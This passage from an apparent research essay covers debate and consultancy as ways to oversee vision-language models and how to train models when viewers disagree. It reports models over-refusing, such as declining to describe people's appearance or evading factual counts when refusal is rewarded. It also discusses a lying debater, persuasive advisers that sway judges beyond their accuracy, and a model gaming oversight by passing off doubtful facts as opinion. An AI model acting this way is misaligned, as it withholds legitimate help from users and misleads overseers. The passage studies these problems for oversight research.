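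The overseer only has to add small numbers and look at one patch. Irving and colleagues describe the same method for counting the prime numbers below an enormous limit, where the judge finally tests a single number. An apple, unlike a number, can lie across a dividing line, so the models need a rule, such as counting it in the half that contains its centre.

Absences and relations can lead to a single place too.

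| Claim | Possible objection | What the overseer checks |
|---|---|---|
| There are 24 apples | "You missed the apple here" | Whether the crop shows an apple, and whether it already has a mark |
| Nobody wears a helmet | "This cyclist does" | Whether the crop shows a helmet on someone's head |
| The plant is to the right of the bench | "There is another bench here, to the right of the plant" | Whether the crop shows a bench, and its coordinates |
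| The plant is behind the bench | "The pot hides part of the bench here" | Which object is in front where the two overlap |

The first model can answer an objection. If the opponent's crop shows a head in a helmet, the first model might reply that the head belongs to a surfer on the holiday poster and ask the overseer to look at a slightly larger crop that includes the poster's edge. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater says a spot in a hidden photograph is a cat's green eye, and the other says it is a blade of grass. The first debater replies that grass would continue above or below the spot. Each reply commits a debater to another claim that the judge could check.

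Whether a relation holds may also depend on how it is worded. If both models accept the same boxes for the plant and the bench but disagree about which is on the right, the overseer has to say whose right is meant. If the claim is "the scene is melancholy", the opponent can point to the laughing cyclists, and the first model can agree that they are laughing without giving up its claim.

An overseer who stops at the first successful objection may reject a right answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total of 46 logs was right only because its errors cancelled out. An opponent could point to a missed log, and a crop would confirm the objection, but the total would still be right. If the models continue until neither has an objection left, the corrections also cancel out, and the total is still 46.

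### What the opponent and the crop have to provide

Training has to reward an opponent for objecting. In the version of debate by Irving and colleagues, one model's gain is the other's loss, so a model that overlooks its rival's mistake gives up a chance to win. If training rewarded the two models for agreeing, both could learn not to challenge each other's mistakes.

The opponent also has to be able to find the error, because otherwise its failure to object is only weak evidence that the claim is true. Suppose that 20% of a model's claims that something is absent are false, that the opponent finds the missing object in 90% of those cases, and that a check always rejects its false objections. A claim that draws no successful objection then has a 0.02 / 0.82 chance of being false, or about 2.4%. If the opponent finds only half of the errors, the chance is 0.10 / 0.90, or about 11%.

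Someone who has the image can plant errors to estimate how good the opponent is. *Multi-Agent Undercover Gaming* similarly alters images and checks whether each model in a discussion notices the change. It does this because debate among models usually assumes rational debaters, even though any of them may describe things that aren't there.

Finally, the overseer must be able to trust the crop. Irving and colleagues stress that debate works only if the evidence the debaters reveal can't be a lie. A program under the overseer's control should therefore cut the disputed crop from the original file, because a debater that supplied its own crop could fake it. The checker who reads the crop must also be reliable. If the crop is too blurred to tell an apple from a ball, the models can't settle the count by arguing, and the better answer is that the count can't be determined from the image. Irving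 and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who shows that a question can't be resolved.

Their own experiment tested a very small version of this. The judge, a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels, was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels. An honest player and a liar then each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, three each, and the honest player won 88.9% of the games. With four pixels instead of six, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these games the liar had to name its digit in advance. The honest player won less often when the liar could change its answer.

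Random pixels are an easy baseline to beat. A later forum post, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, reran the experiment and compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser chose all the evidence. When the judge hadn't been trained on selected evidence, the consultant's answers became less accurate as it got better at choosing persuasive pixels, while debate stayed about as accurate. With such training, debate was no better than consultancy. In one comparison on handwritten digits, the judge was right 95.8% of the time with consultancy and 92.3% with the best form of debate.

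An opponent may therefore be most useful when a judge has weaknesses that a single adviser could exploit. But the judge must still be able to follow the dispute. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that, on text tasks in code, logic and mathematics, debate improved on consultancy once the weaker model acting as judge was above a certain level of ability.

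### A judge that reads only the arguments

Adhikari and Lapata tested debate about images with a judge that could not see the images. The debaters were four small open vision-language models (two versions of Molmo, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL), and the judge was a larger text-only model. The questions came from three benchmarks: MME, which has yes-or-no questions about perception and reasoning; MMMU, which requires college-level knowledge; and MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about pictures.

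Two models debated a question only if they had given different answers, and each defended its own. Some earlier experiments had assigned answers to the debaters, so a model might have to defend one it had not chosen. After two rounds, the judge read the arguments and each debater's detailed description of the image. It rated the arguments for relevance, plausibility and detail, and checked whether they matched the debater's own description. On multiple-choice questions, it could reject both answers.

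For comparison, the researchers also had each model act as a consultant on its own. The table gives accuracy on the questions where each model disagreed with another model.

| Model | Its own answers | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

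The large improvements for the weaker models are partly due to their opponents, who were often right when the weaker models were wrong. The last row is a harder test. A judge that always sided with Qwen2.5-VL when that model took part would have been right 55.0% of the time, so debate added 5.5 percentage points. Consultancy with the same model added nearly as much. On yes-or-no questions, a judge choosing at random between two different answers would be right half the time, and an accuracy of about 60% still leaves many errors.

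Debate had a clearer advantage in limiting persuasion. As consultants, three of the four models convinced the judge more often than they were right. In debates, a model's win rate was roughly in line with its accuracy. But the results got worse for some uneven pairs, such as Molmo-7B-O and Qwen2.5-VL on MME, presumably because a judge who can't see the image sometimes sides with the weaker model.

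Fine-tuning the older model LLaVA-1.5 on the judge's explanations from debates raised its average accuracy from 45.3% to 52.1% on benchmarks it had not trained on. Fine-tuning it on the judge's explanations from consultancy lowered its accuracy to 43.4%.

Mistakes that both models made never reached the judge. The number of debates suggests that an average pair disagreed on about 28% of the questions in MME. These are yes-or-no questions, so exactly one model was right whenever they disagreed. The four models' average accuracy on MME was 75%, which implies that an average pair agreed on a wrong answer to about one question in ten. About two fifths of a typical model's mistakes would then never have been debated.

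Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model with a false description can lead the judge to the wrong conclusion. The consistency check offers little protection, because a model that invents an apple under the bench can mention it in both its description and its arguments. If the other model replies that there is only a shadow, the judge has to choose between two pieces of text. The models have narrowed the dispute to one place, but the judge can't see that part of the image. Adhikari and Lapata suggest giving future judges partial access to the image.

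They report results by benchmark and by pair of models, not by type of claim, so their experiment doesn't show whether debate works better for counts, absences or relations, or whether it works at all for any one of these.

An earlier paper, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), included images in a large comparison of debate and consultancy. The judge saw the images too, so the experiment didn't test an overseer who couldn't see them. Debate was more accurate than consultancy, but the difference in accuracy between debate and the judge answering alone was not statistically significant.

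The study's text tasks are closer to the case of the hidden photograph. The debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, and they supported their arguments with quotations, which a tool checked against the article. Most judges were more accurate after these debates than when they answered without the article, though they did better still when they could read it themselves. A crop of the original image would serve the same purpose as a verified quotation.

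In *Debate with Images* (2026), several models examine a case from opposing viewpoints and must support their claims with this kind of concrete evidence from the image. The method is meant to catch models that have understood a picture but describe it misleadingly, for example by leaving out an important detail. An opponent is well suited to finding omissions because it can point to the missing detail.

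### Would it help to give the judge the image?

An overseer without access could send the photograph and the claim to another model and ask for a verdict. That model could look for the missing apple, but the overseer would need to know whether the model had used the image.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* reports that images barely improved judges' accuracy. Six models chose the better of two answers to a question about an image, and the researchers compared their choices with people's. On one benchmark, GPT-4o matched people's choices 65.5% of the time without the image and 66.5% with it. The largest gain for any model on that benchmark was 2.9 percentage points, and two models did slightly worse with the image. On another benchmark, the largest gain was 4.0 points.

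These gains are small partly because of the benchmark. People preferred the more informative answer in about 68% of its examples, so always choosing that answer would have beaten all six judges without using the images. GPT-4o was 59 points less accurate when the more informative answer was the wrong choice than when it was the right one. The judges often answered correctly when the researchers asked them the question directly, so perceiving the images wasn't their main problem. Performance improved by up to 9.8% when a judge first corrected both answers against the image and then compared them with the corrected version. The models in the study are no longer current.

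Explanations can mislead newer judges as well. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges the same answers with and without an explanation. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation, but only 29.7% with an ordinary one. They also rejected fewer correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. The explanations mostly made them more willing to accept any answer. Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when given an explanation.

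A grounding output can make this worse. On a separate set of questions, the judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers that came without an explanation and 57.5% of those that came with one. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, the judges rejected 50.3%. The box was in the right place even when the answer was wrong. That is another reason to keep the debaters' arguments from the checker who reads a disputed crop.

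Researchers can test whether a judge uses an image by changing the image and seeing whether the verdict changes. Suppose a chart has a bar at 30, but the text being judged says 40. The judge should reject the text. If the researchers then move the bar to 40, a judge that uses the chart should accept the same text. The grounding score is the share of verdicts that change after such edits, minus the share that change after edits that leave the content the same.

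Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, show that a low score can be a false alarm. The judge may have read the original chart correctly and failed to register the edit. To find out, they also tested whether each judge gave a higher score to a correct text than to one with a false visual detail, using the unedited image both times. A judge that ignored the image could do this at most half the time, as long as both texts were equally plausible. Under the paper's assumptions, the two tests together show how many edits the judge missed:

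missed edits = detection rate − grounding score − changes after harmless edits

For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the averages give 0.87 − 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.14, so it missed the edit in about 14% of cases, not counting any trouble it had reading the originals.

The audit covered nine judges on four datasets. In six of the 36 combinations, the grounding score was below 0.20 but the judge detected the false detail more than half the time. In the clearest case, Llama-3.2-Vision detected the false detail in all 22 examples from one dataset but had a grounding score of zero. This may be partly because its rating moved without crossing the line between rejecting and accepting. Someone with only the grounding score would have concluded that this judge ignored the images.

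A detection rate just above half is weak evidence, because one judge reached 64% on one dataset without any image, though possibly by chance. A judge that uses the image can still be unreliable. When the judges had to choose among several answers about charts, they picked one that contradicted the chart between 11% and 71% of the time, and neither test predicted which judges would do this most. Each false detail also concerned a single visual attribute, such as the value of a bar, so the audit doesn't show whether a judge would search a whole photograph for a missing apple.

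### Counting again, one tile at a time

Independent recounts can locate a disagreement without the models having to argue with each other. The overseer's program divides the photograph into tiles, and two models count the apples in each tile without seeing each other's answers. Suppose there are four tiles, and the first model counts 7, 5, 8 and 4 while the second counts 7, 5, 8 and 5. The totals are 24 and 25, but the models disagree only about the last tile, so the overseer can send that tile to a checker or divide it again.

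Counts by tile also expose errors that cancel in the total. If one model counts 7, 5, 8 and 5 and the other counts 7, 6, 7 and 5, both get 25, but they disagree on the second and third tiles, so at least one model miscounted each of those tiles.

The tiles can introduce errors. Jia and colleagues instructed the model to count only objects whose centre was in the tile, but it still marked large objects more than once. When a tile shows only part of an object, the model may not be able to locate its centre. *LVLM-COUNT* avoids cutting through objects by first finding the areas that contain them, then outlining each object and dividing the areas around the outlines. But the model then counts only inside those areas, so an apple alone in a corner may go uncounted if the first step misses it.

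Recounts can fail in the same way as debates between similar models, because both models can miss the same apple. Suppose each model has a 4% chance of missing any given apple. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss at least one of the same 25 apples is about 4%. If each model instead misses half the apples the other misses, the chance rises to about 40%. Either way, the two models' counts would match in any tile where these shared misses were the only errors.

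Vision-language models share many errors. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 models from eight families and estimated that they were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, depending on the benchmark, the majority was wrong even though the best model was right. Better models won't necessarily remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate overall. Two models that count very accurately would make fewer mistakes, but might have a larger share of them in common.

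High confidence doesn't rule out a shared error either. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) presents six examples in which three separately trained models confidently gave the same wrong answer while making little use of the image. The researchers chose these examples because they fit this pattern, so the examples don't show how common it is.

An overseer can estimate how often two models miss the same things by mixing in photographs whose objects people have already counted carefully. If the models agree on a wrong total for 6 of 100 such photographs, their agreement on a new photograph of the same kind deserves about that much doubt. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the human counts, and one based on photographs of apples on a pavement won't apply to satellite images of albatrosses.

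## What should a model be trained to say when observers disagree?

Suppose ten people look at the street photograph, and six call it melancholy while four call it peaceful. They have corrected their mistakes, and they agree about what the question means and what the picture shows, so further checking can't settle the disagreement. Someone still has to choose what the model is trained to say.

The simplest reward picks one of the ten viewers at random and gives the model a point for matching that viewer's answer. If the model says "melancholy" with probability p and "peaceful" otherwise, its chance of a point is

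0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

Suppose 60% of observers say "melancholy", the other 40% all give one different answer, and a model is trained to match an observer chosen at random. The model does best by always saying "melancholy", which matches 60% of the time. Giving the two answers in the same proportions as the observers matches only 52% of the time. Training therefore pushes the model towards a single answer, and it stops giving the minority reading. A split of 51 to 49 would have the same effect, and so would training on majority labels.

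A reader who can't see the photograph then gets the same unqualified sentence, "the scene is melancholy", whether six in ten viewers would agree or all of them would. A model could be trained on at least five other targets.

| Training target | What the model might say |
|---|---|
| A determinate question | "The corners of the man's mouth turn down." |
| The spread of answers | "About six people in ten would call this melancholy, and four peaceful." |
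| The view of a named group | "Most photographers would call this melancholy." |
| A rule fixed by an authority | "A man in a suit sits on a bench under a grey sky", if the rule forbids naming a mood |
| Declining to answer | "I can't tell you the mood of this picture." |

### Describing only what anyone can check

Rewriting a claim works well when observers disagree because of its wording. For example, a claim that something is on the "left" can be rewritten to name a frame of reference. If the claim is about a person's mood, the model can describe the person's mouth and let the reader judge the feeling. An overseer can then send a crop of the face to an independent checker to check that description.

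Some blind people already edit AI text this way. *ADCanvas* (2026) reports on blind and low-vision creators who used AI to write audio description, a spoken account of what is on screen. One creator objected to a line about "optional" chocolate chips, because the word came from text in the video and nothing in the action supported it, and changed the line to mention the text. Models can learn similar restraint. Panda and colleagues found that more specific prompts, and further training on preferred answers, substantially reduced unsupported guesses about the people in pictures.

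The main objection is that the rewritten claim answers a different question. Someone choosing a picture for a condolence card needs to know its mood. The model also still chooses which details to mention, and it could give readers opposite impressions by describing either the grey sky and the man's mouth or the laughing cyclists and the beach poster. Checking each sentence separately wouldn't reveal this, because every sentence would be true.

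Interpretation can also save words. *Comparing British and American Audio Description of Movies* (Sterner, Lascarides and Keller, 2026) discusses a lecture scene in *Oppenheimer*. The describer who adapted the American script for Britain added that Oppenheimer looks "slightly nervous", without describing his lips or eyes. The researchers presume the describer did this because the gap in the dialogue was very short.

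### Reporting the spread of answers

To keep the minority reading, training can score the probabilities a model gives instead of a single answer. Under a proper scoring rule, the model gets its best expected score by giving the true shares. One such rule, log loss, penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the viewer's actual answer. If the model gives "melancholy" a probability of q, then

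expected loss = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at about 0.67, when q is 0.6. It rises to 0.98 when q is 0.9 and grows without limit as q approaches 1, because four viewers in ten give an answer to which the model assigns almost no probability.

Soft labels do this by training the model on the shares, 0.6 and 0.4, instead of the majority label. Using the answer of one randomly chosen viewer for each picture has the same effect on average, but with more noise. A developer with only one label per picture can therefore still train the model to match the spread of answers, as long as the label isn't a majority vote. But measuring how well the model matches that spread on a particular picture requires many viewers.

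*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label on three datasets, with the rest of the training procedure unchanged. In the table, divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the annotators' shares, so lower is better.

| Material | Annotators per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Divergence, majority labels | Divergence, soft labels |
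|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs of objects and animals | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |
| Natural language inference | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness of text | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |

Soft labels did not measurably lower accuracy. They reduced divergence by 32% for the photographs, 13% for inference and 16% for politeness. The paper gives 32% as the average, but these figures average about 20%. The models were small classifiers choosing from a fixed list, and Singh and colleagues leave models that write text to later work.

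Some researchers argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the spread of their answers is the correct training target. But soft labels, which record that spread, preserve mistakes as well as legitimate differences of opinion. The researchers' own photographs show the problem. If some people call a blurred animal a cat and others a dog, the spread records how hard the picture is to read, but the animal is still one or the other. *Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering* (2025) builds its distribution of human answers from ten annotators' responses and each annotator's confidence. That can reduce the influence of guesses, but not of confident mistakes, such as those about the colour of the dress.

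How the model summarises the spread matters too. Suppose the ten viewers rate the photograph from 0 (peaceful) to 2 (melancholy), with four choosing 0 and six choosing 2. The average is 1.2, so a model that reported the average would call the scene mildly melancholy, which is nobody's view. For such cases, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an opposition index:

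index = 2 × (smaller of the low and high shares) × (1 − middle share)

The index is 0.8 for the photograph and would be 0 if everyone chose the middle. Zhang and Çöltekin trained models to predict disagreement about offensive, hateful and toxic comments from the text alone. The best correlation between predicted and actual variance ranged from about 0.31 to 0.45 across datasets, and the models often underestimated opposition on the most divided comments. A model trained to report a spread may therefore be least reliable when observers are most divided, which is when the spread matters most.

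### How closely do vision-language models match people?

In their study of VariNLI-VE, Riedler and colleagues also compared people's answers with those of 13 open vision-language models. For each statement, they compared the probabilities a model gave to "true", "false" and "neither" with the share of five people who chose each answer. Their main measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities and the shares. It is 0 when they match exactly and 1 when they don't overlap. If people split six to four in favor of "melancholy", a model that was certain of it would be 0.4 away.

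With captions, the closest model was 0.185 away from people on average. With images, the closest was 0.388 away and the furthest 0.561. Some of this distance is chance, because five people are a small sample. If the true split were six to four, a model that predicted it exactly would still be about 0.17 away from a typical group of five. But chance can't explain most of the distance for images.

Much of the gap between the models' answers and people's seems to come from misreading the pictures. The highest rate of agreement with the majority label was 61.8% on images, compared with 91.4% on captions. When most people thought the image made a statement false, the models agreed between 3.8% and 41.8% of the time. Even on images that most people thought left the statement undecided, the closest model was 0.287 away from people's answers.

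The models' uncertainty also correlated only weakly with human disagreement, with a median correlation of 0.235 for captions and 0.147 for images. An overseer therefore can't treat a model's uncertainty as a sign that people would disagree. The models were fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't train them to predict the shares. The results are a reason not to infer human opinion from a model's ordinary probabilities, but they don't show how well a model trained for the purpose could do.

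One advantage of a stated spread is that an overseer can test it as a factual prediction. If a model gives "60% melancholy" for each of 100 photographs, the overseer can show each photograph to one new viewer, and about 60 of the viewers should say "melancholy". A model could pass this test by giving 60% to every photograph in a collection where that is the average, so the overseer should also compare photographs that received different predictions.

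### Speaking for a named group

A single spread of answers can hide differences between groups, such as English, Chinese and Arabic speakers looking at the same paintings. A model could instead learn to report what most members of a particular group would say. Xu and Jurgens describe jury learning, a method that predicts individual annotators' votes and lets someone choose the make-up of the jury.

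That choice can decide the answer. Suppose five of the ten viewers are photographers, and four of them say "melancholy", while only two of the other five do. If those proportions hold more widely, a jury of ten photographers would probably favour "melancholy" by eight to two, and a jury of ten non-photographers would probably favour "peaceful" by six to four.

Many datasets don't record who the annotators were. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) group annotators by their answers instead. They calculate how often each pair agrees, with a correction for chance where each item has one label, and put people who tend to agree in the same cluster. In one set of posts in Nigerian Pidgin, this sorted eleven annotators into three clusters. They tested the method on 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech, and found that it improved on both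 majority voting and modeling each annotator separately.

However, they scored the final predictions against the majority label. The results therefore show that the clusters help predict the majority label, but not that the model represents minority views well. The clusters also have no meaningful names, so a statement like "Viewers in cluster 2 find this peaceful" doesn't help a reader decide whether to share that reaction.

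Named groups are easier to understand but can mislead. Xu and Jurgens warn that group identity doesn't reliably predict what an individual will say, and that its effect varies by task. In the example, one photographer in five disagrees with the photographers' majority. A model that infers a user's taste from their age or language may describe a reaction that the user wouldn't have.

### Following a rule, or declining

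According to Sterner and colleagues, American guidelines for audio description treat all subjective interpretation as unacceptable, while British guidelines permit some where it reduces confusion. They compared professional American and British descriptions of the same 206 films and found that the British ones used more subjective adjectives and modifiers. This is the difference one would expect from the guidelines, but they may not be the only cause, because the two sets of descriptions also differ in other ways.

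A developer could use such a rule as a training reward. *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (2026) includes a scoring guide for human and AI raters that gives five points to a description that keeps to visible facts and one point to a description whose interpretation seriously interferes with the story. A model trained on those scores would learn to leave out the mood of the street photograph, regardless of what the ten viewers thought.

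Rules make models more predictable, but the rules themselves need interpretation. In the same guide, a description earns three points if interpretive language is "evident enough to affect neutrality" but only two if "some" subjective commentary is present, even though the second sounds like the milder fault. The American description of the nuclear test in *Oppenheimer* calls Oppenheimer's face "awed" and the smoke "ghostly", although the American guidelines forbid interpretation. Sterner and colleagues consider complete objectivity impossible. The more serious objection is that describers can follow a rule without serving their audience.

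A model should decline to answer when the answer depends on a fact outside the image. For example, it is true and useful to say "The photograph doesn't show why the photographer took it." But a model that declined to make any disputed claim would withhold a lot of information. One creator in the *ADCanvas* study wanted details of people's appearance, but the AI replied that it avoided "assumptions or categorizations based on appearance".

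A model that often refuses can still add unsupported interpretations. In tests by Panda and colleagues, Mistral-Small-3.1 wholly or partly declined to describe the person in 34.8% of cases, yet added unsupported interpretations in 42.8%. Phi-4 declined in 7.9% of cases and added them in only 12.7%.

Rewarding refusals can also make a model evasive about facts. Suppose a matching answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and declining 0.7. The model will decline to describe the mood, since "melancholy" would earn only 0.6 on average. It will also decline to count the apples if it is 60% sure that there are 25, even though there is a correct count and the model might find it by looking again.

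### What blind readers want to hear

Blind readers often prefer facts to interpretation, at least for charts. Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021), in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, asked 30 blind and 90 sighted people to rank four kinds of chart description by usefulness:

- how the chart is built, such as its axes and colours
- statistics, such as the highest value
- overall trends and patterns
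- context and explanation, such as the cause of a fall in share prices

Blind readers ranked statistics and trends highest, while sighted readers preferred trends and explanations. In their comments, 19 of the 30 blind readers (63%) insisted that descriptions leave out the author's interpretation and context. Of the 90 sighted readers, 4 (4%) wanted these excluded. One blind reader wanted time to interpret the numbers before reading anyone's analysis.

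This is weaker evidence about mood than it may seem, because the fourth kind of description mixed opinion with facts that weren't in the chart, such as the 2008 financial crisis, and the 63% were rejecting both. Blind readers also valued having trends pointed out, even though they didn't want to be told what to make of them, and the researchers classify statements about trends as dependent on a perceiver.

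Even with art, many blind art lovers want the facts before the interpretation. *Understanding Visual Arts Experiences of Blind People* (2023) reports interviews with 15 people and a survey of another 220. Interviewees complained that friends and guides mixed opinions into their descriptions, which left listeners less room for their own imagination. One had stopped looking up paintings online because there was no way to filter out other people's feelings. But many wanted to hear other interpretations once they knew what the picture contained.

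In the survey, 65 people (29.5%) chose the ability to filter out subjective interpretation as one of their three most important improvements, which placed it sixth of eight options. The other 70.5% may have cared more about touchable versions of the art or a shared vocabulary, so their choices don't show that they wanted interpretation. The researchers suggest letting people switch between objective descriptions and subjective opinions.

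*ViDscribe* (Cheema, Elahimanesh and colleagues, 2026) let eight blind people switch between objective and subjective AI descriptions of online videos. Participants changed settings for 51 videos, using objective description for 37 and subjective for 14. Objective was the default, so for some of the 37 they may have changed only the length or frequency. They chose subjective description more often for entertainment (3 of 5 videos) and for film and animation (5 of 14), but one participant found the subjective description of a *Kill Bill* trailer "too subjective".

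Other evidence also suggests that preferences depend on purpose. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) cites earlier research in which people rarely wanted subjective details in image descriptions, but notes that blind people ask remote sighted helpers for opinions on clothing. A blind neuroscientist quoted in *Querying Multimodal Scientific Papers with AI* (2026) wants the interpretation of a figure before a description of its appearance, because the meaning helps him picture it. Many of the art lovers preferred the opposite order.

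A description can serve both readers who want interpretation and readers who don't if it marks which parts are observation and which are interpretation. *CANVAS* (2026) draws that conclusion from research on museum description, including work by Neves, who argues for subjective description with analogies to touch and sound. But labeling interpretation or letting readers turn it on doesn't settle the training target, because it leaves open whose interpretation the model should give.

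### Who has to choose?

Developers choose a training target even if they never discuss it, since keeping only the majority label drops minority readings. Annotation data can inform the choice by showing how large a split is and whether groups differ, but it can't show whether a reading shared by four viewers in ten deserves a mention, or whether the photographers' view should count for more. Xu and Jurgens make a similar point about fairness research in this field, which they call "descriptive rather than normative". It measures how models treat different groups without establishing how they should treat them.

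When observers disagree, the choice of what a model should say has to depend on the purpose of the description and the interests of the people it affects. If a blind person wants a description of an artwork, their own preference seems the best guide. An official report on police footage also affects the person filmed, who could suffer if a model calls them "agitated". A public rule that the model must describe observable behaviour is easier to defend in that case than a setting each officer can change. A broadcast audience can't easily negotiate with the describer, which is a reason for a common standard, provided that blind people help to write it.

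For most everyday descriptions, a model can be trained both to describe what is visible and to estimate how viewers would interpret it. It could say that a man sits apart under a grey sky while three cyclists laugh, and add on request that about six viewers in ten would find the picture melancholy and four would find it peaceful. It should not treat the number of apples in a picture this way, because that question has one correct answer.

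### What happens if a claim gets the wrong target?

Suppose two models debate whether an image is "melancholy" or "peaceful", and training treats this question of taste as having a right answer. The reward goes to the model whose answer the judge prefers. Showing the judge a crop of the image can't settle the question, so training favours whatever sways the judge, such as vivid wording or a confident tone. A model could then use the same habits in a factual dispute, such as one about the apples in an image.

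The opposite mistake is to treat errors of fact as differences of opinion. In the earlier example, ten annotators first counted one 23, three 24s, four 25s, one 26 and one 27, and all reached 25 after checking. If a developer trained on the first answers with log loss, a model that copied their spread would have an expected loss of 1.42. A model that gave 96% to the correct answer, 25, and 1% to each of the others would have an expected loss of 2.78, so training would penalise the more accurate model.

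Models might also learn to exploit the classification. If opinions are checked less strictly than facts, a model can earn more reward by presenting a doubtful factual claim as an impression, such as "the street feels like a place where nobody bothers with helmets". The model being rewarded therefore shouldn't decide which of its claims are matters of opinion.

When the classification is uncertain, the decision depends on what each mistake would cost. Let T be the cost of treating taste as fact, and F the cost of treating a fact as taste. Treating the claim as determinate has the lower expected cost if

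chance that the claim has a right answer > T / (T + F)

If excusing an error about a drawn weapon is nine times as bad as arguing pointlessly about taste, a claim should go through the checks for facts whenever the chance that it has a right answer is above 10%. A claim with a 77% chance of having no right answer still has a 23% chance of having one, so it should be checked. For captions in a holiday album, the two mistakes might be closer to equally bad, and the same claim could count as opinion.

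The second mistake, treating a fact as an opinion, is also harder to notice. If a developer treats a count as an opinion, nobody will be surprised when people give different numbers, and the miscount can remain in the data indefinitely. Treating mood as a fact is easier to catch because new viewers will keep objecting to the answers. One precaution is to take a random sample of the claims classified as opinion and give them the same slow recount or expert review as a disputed fact.
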